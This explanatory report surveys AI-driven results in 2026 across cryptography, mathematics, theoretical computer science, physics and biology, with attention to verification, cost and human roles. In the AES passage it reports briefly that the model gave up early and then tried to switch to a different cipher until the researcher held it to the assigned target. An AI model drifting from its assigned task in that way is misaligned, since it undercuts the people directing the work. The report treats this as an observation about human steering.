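Biology rarely has such a checker. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of agents analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents suggested possible biological mechanisms for scientists to test. If those suggestions were as unreliable as the 110 results that pass the 1% checker, a laboratory would have to test about eleven of them to find each true one.

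Even in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, somebody has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, although *On mass-produced math* notes that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

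### HAWK: one researcher, 60 hours and $100,000

Outsiders don't know what went into most AI discoveries. An exception is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message came from its sender and wasn't altered). HAWK's designers built it to resist future quantum computers and entered it in a US government contest to choose new standards. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had found a much faster way to break it.

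One Anthropic researcher supervised the work. This person had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in the branch of cryptography that HAWK uses. Several agents with access to mathematical software and published papers worked together. They reviewed the literature, reasoned about possible attacks and ran experiments. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

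HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Other researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack HAWK, but they didn't know whether finding one was feasible. The agents found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

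The result was easy to check because the attack can be run on a key for the smallest version of HAWK, where it either recovers the secret or doesn't. Some of HAWK's designers work at Leiden University, whose *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) treats the weakness as real.

Anthropic published a second result the same day, and the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) called the two "very different in quality". The second was an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It also cost roughly $100,000 and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. But it requires 2^105 encrypted messages, so nobody can run it to see whether it works.

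Mythos Preview came up with the AES attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At nearly two person-months per result, checking the 110 results in the worked example would take one person about 18 years.

The $100,000 for HAWK covers the computing for one successful search, but not the researcher's salary or the cost of training the model. Anthropic then looked for attacks on other ciphers and reported several, but did not say how many searches failed. If there were nine failures at the same price for every success, each success would have cost a million dollars.

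### Attempts that fail together

The AES project also shows why the calculation with 10,000 attempts is too optimistic. In the first runs, the model gave up, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. Thousands more runs with the same instructions would probably have ended the same way, because every copy has the same training and tends to make the same misjudgements. The researcher got past this by telling the model, in one message, that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a good deal of prompting.

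Suppose instead that the model can never solve 99 problems out of 100, but solves the remaining one on average once every ten attempts. Its average success rate is still one in a thousand. But if it makes 10,000 attempts at a problem picked at random, its chance of succeeding at least once is now about 1%, compared with 99.995% in the original example. After the first few hundred failures, more of the same attempts are almost useless, and it makes more sense to change the approach.

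OpenAI seems to have understood this, because it encouraged its groups to explore different approaches to Navier–Stokes. The HAWK attack may also have depended on a disagreement between two agents. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but the other kept working on it and found a way to use it. They exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

Sharing results also makes attempts depend on one another, which often helps. An agent that starts from a solution to the Euler problem is more likely to solve Navier–Stokes than one that starts from nothing. But a mistake can spread in the same way, and then thousands of agents build on it.

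A copy of the model that reviews a proof may well miss the flaw that the first copy missed, so approval from ten copies is much weaker evidence than approval from ten independent referees. False results would then tend to come in bunches, perhaps none on one problem and thousands on the next. Lean and a running attack are more trustworthy partly because they don't rely on the model's judgement.

### What people do, and what companies keep to themselves

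People chose the target in each of these projects, and sometimes had to hold the model to it. During the AES work, the model tried to switch to another cipher, and the researcher told it not to. The researcher had also moved it from six rounds to seven, because the goal was to beat existing attacks. In these short messages, the researcher was deciding what was worth finding. A research roundup from February, Anthropic (2026), argues that tests of AI will have to move from solving problems to working out which problems to solve.

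In everyday research, the division of labour between scientists and AI is less clear. *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November report on more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. They also stayed involved after handing tasks over.

After an AI system produces a result, people have to read it, and there is no settled way to organise this. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that the outside experts OpenAI had recruited recommended three different ways of releasing its three late-October results.

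Anthropic published the researcher's AES prompts and the model's written reasoning when it found the key idea, but hasn't explained in the same detail how it trained the model. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes leaves out the model's name, the training method and the cost. At the AES project's rate of about $100,000 per billion output tokens, OpenAI's successful effort would have cost around $13 million. That is a very rough guess because it applies Anthropic's prices to OpenAI's model.

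The October release was similar. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, along with what it calls "reasoning traces", which are really compressed summaries of the model's attempts. They estimate that each result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. But OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about eleven times as much, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

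## What has AI discovered in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics?

In about a year, AI systems went from finding existing answers in old papers to settling some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most of the big results are in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check a proof line by line. There are fewer in theoretical physics, and only a small group has seen the most ambitious one.

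### From old papers to open problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it (Live in the Future, 2026). GPT-5 had discovered nothing new, though finding a forgotten paper can save a mathematician months of work.

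The real results of that period were small, and people did much of the work. According to OpenAI, a researcher who later joined its staff spent three late nights going back and forth with ChatGPT to solve an open problem about Nesterov acceleration, a standard way of speeding up the search for a function's minimum.

A physics result from February 2026 shows how far the models had come. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate how likely each outcome of a gluon collision is from a quantity called an amplitude. According to a standard argument, a certain family of amplitudes is always zero at the simplest level of approximation. A group of physicists that included Andrew Strominger of Harvard and Alex Lupsasca, who also works with OpenAI, realised that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.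 They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very long formulas.

The physicists found the question and worked out the first cases. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro then shortened the formulas, spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of the model proved the guess in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked it by standard methods. A year earlier, according to OpenAI, Lupsasca had found ChatGPT useful for chores and for polishing drafts, but not reliable for physics.

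In May an internal OpenAI model needed much less help with the unit distance problem. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that produce more of these pairs, by a factor that grows as a fixed power of *n*. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

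The model used known tools where nobody had thought to use them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture, which would have given them little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample.

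The same thing may have happened with the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. A polynomial map takes each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can land in the same place.

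On 19 July, during the football World Cup final, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a map that breaks the rule. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who later worked on the Riemann hypothesis, had given it the problem at the suggestion of Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The three coordinates of the new point are:

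- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map doubles volumes and flips them like a mirror. But it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), which anyone can confirm by hand in a few minutes. Mathematicians had verified the whole counterexample by the next morning, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

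In August OpenAI published ten more results in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. The model that found them, an early version of Astra, also helped people write the papers and then wrote the Lean proofs.

An AI proof from the same month settled a 50-year-old conjecture about networks. It showed that if no single link holds two big parts of a network together, at most eight loops can cover every link exactly twice. Scientific American reported that the proof needed few new ideas, and that AI companies seemed to be finding easy problems with a reputation for being hard. That was a fair description of the summer's results, but nobody thought the Navier–Stokes problem looked easy.

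### Navier–Stokes: can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous and ignoring its molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or "blow-up", in which the speed at some point grows without limit in finite time.

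The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the problem has four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves it. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Statements C and D are that a flow can break down in those two settings when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's agents proved C and D.

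Mathematicians had worked on the question since 1934, when Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense but couldn't show that these solutions stay smooth. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against a singularity because it evens out differences in speed. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence of a singularity in a fluid without viscosity spinning inside a cylinder, but it formed at the wall, and the Clay problem has no walls. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity.

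The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inward. Its core speeds up as it shrinks, and becomes more elongated because its width shrinks slightly faster than its length. The speed can become infinite without infinite energy if the fast region shrinks quickly enough. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives formulas for how the flow scales. When the core becomes 1,000 times narrower, its speed grows by a factor of slightly more than 1,000, while its volume falls by a factor of about a billion. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so each drop of fluid in the core has about a million times as much energy as before, but the core's total energy falls to about a thousandth because its volume is so much smaller.

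The difficult part was keeping the outside force smooth, as the Clay problem requires. You can write down any flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and call whatever fails to balance "the force", but a force obtained this way usually becomes infinite or jagged at the moment the speed becomes infinite.

The agents got around this by adding fine, fast ripples to the vortex. Suppose the velocity in a ripple alternates between +1 and −1. The average velocity is zero, so the ripple hardly changes the overall flow. But the momentum that a fluid carries along depends on products of velocities, and the average of the squared velocity is 1, so the ripple can still push on the vortex. The agents chose ripples whose average push cancels the badly behaved part of the force. This leaves a smaller error, which they corrected by repeatedly adding more ripples. The remaining force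 is smooth and falls to zero at the singular point faster than any power of the distance to it.

Humans did much of the groundwork. Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build singularities by stacking infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the layers added up to a force that was not smooth. OpenAI's agents needed a similar stack of layers with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

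People at OpenAI also chose the problem and steered the agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and describes it as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, which suggests that the $13 million estimate based on Anthropic's prices is too high.

Pearl reported that after Astra verified the proof in Lean, some readers worried that the statement checked there was weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. This concern matters less now that mathematicians have gone through the argument themselves. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote a two-part guide to OpenAI's 166-page manuscript, ending with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). On 27 November, less than twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement,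 they published a complete proof of their own. Their proof keeps two of the main ideas but drops several stages of the construction and replaces the endless chain of ripple corrections with a more direct calculation.

Lei and Ren show that if the fluid is already moving at the start, the outside force can be as small as you like. This partly answers the possible objection that the force is mainly responsible for the blow-up. They also report that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, have announced a blow-up with no outside force, which would answer the question as most people would ask it.

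Other mathematicians are looking for the limits of the construction. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies flows that share the construction's main features but have an analytic force. Unlike a merely smooth function, an analytic function is determined everywhere by its values in any small region. It can't be zero along with all its derivatives at one point, as the force in OpenAI's construction is, unless it is zero all around that point.

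The result changes nothing for engineers. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so a singularity is where the equations stop describing the fluid.

### 3SUM and shortest paths: two old speed limits

On 5 October Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT published faster methods for two textbook problems. An internal Anthropic model had discovered the central algorithm.

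The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 9, for example, the first three do. The obvious approach is to take every pair and look for the number that would bring the total to zero. A list of *n* numbers has about *n*²/2 pairs, so the work grows with the square of *n*.

The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest distance between every pair of towns on a road map. The standard method checks, for each pair, whether going through a third town makes the trip shorter. With *n* towns, that takes about *n*³ steps.

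For decades researchers managed only tiny improvements, which never lowered the exponents 2 and 3. They came to assume that nobody ever would, and these assumptions became the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. The evidence for them was thin. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a Computational Complexity post he had drafted two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gave two reasons for believing the 3SUM hypothesis. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and he thought the hypothesis was true. He wished for stronger evidence, like the theorem that a fast method for the problem SAT would give fast methods for an enormous class of other problems.

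Computer scientists had a web of reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another. If you can turn 3SUM into problem B, then a fast method for B gives you a fast method for 3SUM. Researchers had used this to argue that B must be hard. But the same reduction also means that a fast method for B could disprove both hypotheses at once.

B turned out to be a problem about matching. Suppose there are *N* people in London, *N* people in Paris and a small number *D* of clubs. Given a list of pairs, each with one Londoner and one Parisian, you have to count the clubs that each pair has in common. One approach is to check the pairs one at a time. Another is to fill in the whole *N*-by-*N* table with a fast method for multiplying matrices, which wastes effort on pairs that aren't on the list.

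The model found a way to run the fast method while skipping most of the wasted work. Suppose there are 100 clubs and you want one pair in ten. Ignoring constant factors, comparing pairs takes about ten steps per cell of the table, filling in the whole table takes about one, and the new method takes about 0.75. The saving is modest here but grows with the number of clubs. The theorem that guarantees it applies only if each city has at least 10^36 people.

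Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the one for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. For 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers, the old exponent gives 10^18 steps and the new one about 1.6% fewer, ignoring constant factors. At a billion steps a second, that would save about six months from a computation lasting more than 31 years. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. In practice, even the 1.6% saving would probably disappear, because the new method does more complicated work at each step.

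So nobody will use the new algorithm to plan a route, but it changes the theory a good deal. Dozens of problems had seemed stuck because they were at least as hard as one of these two, and many now have faster methods too. One is comparing branching structures, which biologists do to study RNA. The paper calls this a success for its field, because the field's reductions between problems let one new algorithm speed up so many of them.

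People did a large share of the work before and after the discovery. The algorithm builds on a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith and an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. After Claude's discovery, they simplified the algorithm, strengthened it and worked out more of its consequences. Claude then checked the main results in Lean.

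Other researchers soon rebuilt the result in their own ways. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, took nine days to produce a simpler argument with slightly worse exponents. In November, within six weeks of the model's result, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to sums of any larger odd number of terms.

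### The exponential time hypothesis

Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed three assumptions at the foundation of their field, and their paper refuted two of them. The third is a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis. Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced that the exponential time hypothesis itself is false, which means the stronger version is false too.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a problem with *n* true-or-false variables. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Researchers had found much faster methods, but the exponent was always some fixed fraction of *n*. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that with any method, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

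OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows roughly as *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The factor log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

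But the fraction shrinks very slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, it is 4/4 = 1 for 65,536 variables, which is no faster than trying every possibility. For 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits, it is 8/16, or one half. The best older methods have an exponent of about 0.39*n*, so they would still be faster.

The constants make matters far worse. Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Anthropic published its own algorithm a day after OpenAI. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same type can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, which is more than any computer could store.

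This is a setback for theorists, because hundreds of papers start by assuming the hypothesis. For example, it implied that the obvious way to find *k* people who all know one another in a large crowd was about as good as possible. That may still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on a weaker assumption from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that the exponent can't get as low as *n*^0.99, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms come nowhere near that. Under the weaker assumption, many of the old conclusions would survive in a slightly weaker form.

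The result does not extend to all hard problems either. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also leaves open whether P equals NP, which would take a vastly faster algorithm to settle.

OpenAI asked Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT to lead efforts to verify and explain the proof. Lean has verified a version with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days.

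Humans seem to have contributed little to finding the algorithm and, at first, to have understood little of it. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with the discovery, and its Lean proof lets readers trust the result without following the argument. The paper's page on Hexagon, a paper-sharing site, is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

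### Waves, needles and particles

OpenAI announced two other results on the same day. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus, as ripples do when they move in from the edge of a round pond and pile up in the middle. The conjecture is that very strong focusing can't last, so at a typical moment the wave is much calmer than at its peak.

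It also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets of points that contain a needle of length one pointing in every direction. If the needles overlap cleverly, such a set can have zero volume. The conjecture is that the set must still have the same dimension as the space around it, where dimension is a finer measure of size than volume.

OpenAI's model proved local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key was an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed. That sounds more inventive than applying known tools to a new problem. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

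The third announcement, in physics, concerned quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. Physicists use QCD with great success, but nobody had proved that it exists mathematically, as a fully defined object free of contradictions. OpenAI says its model has proved this for QCD and for a theory that completes the Standard Model. One of the Millennium problems requires a closely related proof, but it also requires a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in such a theory has a mass above zero. The description Pearl quotes doesn't mention a mass gap.

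Outsiders can't judge the physics result yet. OpenAI reported Lean checks for the other two results but not for this one, and the physicists it recruited decided to write up the work themselves before releasing anything. Until they release it, the physics result is much weaker evidence than the proofs that anyone can download and check.

A smaller physics result can be inspected, and the human contribution to it is clearer. Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked with GPT-6 Astra on defining the Standard Model on a lattice, or grid of points. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and physicists have long struggled to reproduce this on a lattice. Craig presents a candidate solution in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. As with the gluon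 result in February, a physicist led and the model did much of the detailed work, but the model could now handle more detail.

### What came before Altman's statement, and what came after

Two more major results followed. On 20 November Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on a single line. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the proof guarantees that a simple formula gets within about 1.1 million of that number. The proof also covers the weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, that these zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

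In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space you can continuously deform into a sphere must also match it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. A Lean proof confirms the main result.

Altman spoke on an unknown day in November, so the dates only partly show which results could have influenced him.

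| Announced | Result | System | Could it have prompted the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gluon formula | GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal version | Yes, but it was minor by November |
| May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model | Yes |
| July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes breakdown proved | Internal OpenAI model, 10,000 agents | Yes |
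| 5 October | 3SUM and APSP hypotheses refuted | Internal Anthropic model | Yes |
| 26 October | Exponential time hypothesis refuted | Internal OpenAI model | Yes |
| 26 October | Local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures proved | Internal OpenAI model | Yes |
| 26 October | Existence of QCD (not yet public) | Internal OpenAI model | Yes |
| 15 November | Candidate lattice definition | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, since he could have seen it early |
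| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Internal Claude models | Only if he spoke late in the month |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model | Only if OpenAI already had it |

OpenAI had its local smoothing proof for eight days before the public heard of it, so Altman may also have known in late November about the exotic spheres result in the last row, in which case it was part of his reason for speaking. If he didn't know, the result is a small test of his statement, and together with the Riemann hypothesis result it shows that the results of September and October were not just luck.

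The test is limited, though, because people had posed both problems long before. Almost every result in the table answers a question that somebody else had asked, sometimes more than a century ago. The results are strong evidence that AI can solve the problems people give it, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can find problems worth solving.

Many of them are also disproofs. The unit distance, Jacobian, 3SUM, APSP and exponential time results all overturned statements that most experts believed or at least relied on. Wood's explanation for the unit distance problem may apply to the others too: people had left many false conjectures largely unexamined, and machines are now working through them, even when the effort may be wasted. If this were the only explanation, the discoveries would slow down once those conjectures ran out. But experts believed the Riemann hypothesis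 and spent more than 160 years trying to prove it, so neglect can't explain that one.

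## What has AI discovered in biology, chemistry and other experimental sciences?

In the experimental sciences, AI has mostly produced promising leads, plus some molecules that work in a first laboratory test. Few results have got much further. One AI-designed drug did well in a small trial with patients. There is no sign yet that outside groups have repeated the most publicised results of 2026.

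### From hypothesis to reproduced finding

A hypothesis is a proposed effect or explanation that nobody has tested yet. Suppose an AI system reads the literature and suggests that an old blood-pressure drug would slow Parkinson's disease. If a laboratory then finds that the drug protects nerve cells in a dish, it has confirmed only a narrow version of the hypothesis. The finding is much firmer once other groups get the same result with their own cells, or once the drug helps patients.

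*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an idea for a discovery when it is only ready to test. This mistake is easy to make with AI because a language model can describe an untested mechanism as fluently as an established one.

### A strange pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. The company's scientists had asked the agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools.

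The database contained 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Biologists normally search such databases with programs that sort sequences by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these programs miss any oddity nobody thought to list. A human expert might spot one but can't read billions of sequences.

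*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and worked for 21.5 hours without human input. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The work used 215.6 million tokens, about 1/600 as many as the winning effort on Navier–Stokes.

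An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noticed "by eye", as it put it, that a stretch kept repeating. According to Constantin, it reported the pattern only after counting the repeats, looking for similar systems and checking earlier papers. Yoon and colleagues later traced the agent's ability to notice the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

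Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a similar row stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. But ART has none of the *cas* genes that are found near a CRISPR row.

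Anthropic's scientists then took over and showed in the laboratory that the virus copies the row into a set of distinct short RNAs. In data others had published on a *Staphylococcus* virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests they have a function. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

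There is good evidence that the pattern exists, since anyone can look up the DNA and count the repeats, but almost none for its purpose. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing", as quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Some biologists were angrier, including one who wrote, in a post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026). Who found it first is also disputed, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen researcher says the finding matches his team's earlier work.

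Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) argues that unexplained patterns deserve attention. Biologists first noticed CRISPR in 1987 as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, and they took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. But a list of famous successes leaves out the unusual repeats that led nowhere.

People had posed almost all of the mathematical problems in advance, whereas in the ART work nobody had asked the agent about repeats. The agent noticed an anomaly and judged it worth pursuing. People wrote the brief it worked within, but this is still a small step towards a system that finds its own questions.

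### 1,946 agents and the mouse brain

The PerturbAI project started from a large experiment that people had already done. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Shi, Korshunova et al., 2026) describes an atlas of what happens in the mouse brain when individual genes stop working properly. In Perturb-seq, researchers disrupt different genes in different cells and measure which other genes each cell is using. The atlas covers 1,947 disruptions of disease-associated genes and more than 7.7 million cells, an average of roughly 4,000 per disruption.

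For each disrupted gene, this gives a long list of other genes that became more or less active. To work out what the list means, a biologist would read what others have written about those genes and try to think of a mechanism that connects them, then do the same for the next disrupted gene.

OpenAI, the San Francisco company PerturbAI and the California institute Scripps Research gave this job to 1,946 agents running GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for biology. The agents finished in 32 minutes. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes one of their leads, that cells with a faulty *Dctn1* gene increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol. The researchers suggest that cholesterol transport may be linked to the death of nerve cells in brain disease, and say that experiments must test this.

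The researchers tested the quality of the reports by giving experts 20 pairs, each with one report from the swarm and one from a single agent, without revealing which was which. In 60 judgments, the experts preferred the swarm's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. In the largest workload, the swarm cited more than 700 sources, compared with 11 for the single agent.

This shows that the swarm wrote better reports, but a well-sourced and persuasive explanation can still be wrong. The comparison with human speed is also uncertain. The researchers project that one person would need months to a year for the same work, but they assumed how long each disruption and paper would take to review instead of timing a biologist.

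OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* is fairly careful in describing what the agents produced. The title uses the word "leads", and the text is about finding the next experiment worth doing. The leads are hypotheses, and the announcement reports no laboratory tests of them.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, went further by testing some of their system's ideas. Co-Scientist is a group of agents that run on Google's Gemini models. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks them by comparing them in pairs. The system rewrites the best ones and repeats the process.

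Across 203 research goals, the ratings from these tournaments kept rising as the system spent longer on a problem. This is weak evidence by itself, because the system was rating its own work. Human experts also preferred Co-Scientist's answers when they compared several AI systems' answers to 11 biomedical problems without knowing which system wrote which, but they too were judging written ideas, not experimental results.

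The laboratory work is more informative. Co-Scientist used the published literature to propose many drugs, already in use for other diseases, that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose which to test, and several drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells in a dish at doses a patient could plausibly take. However, most substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments.

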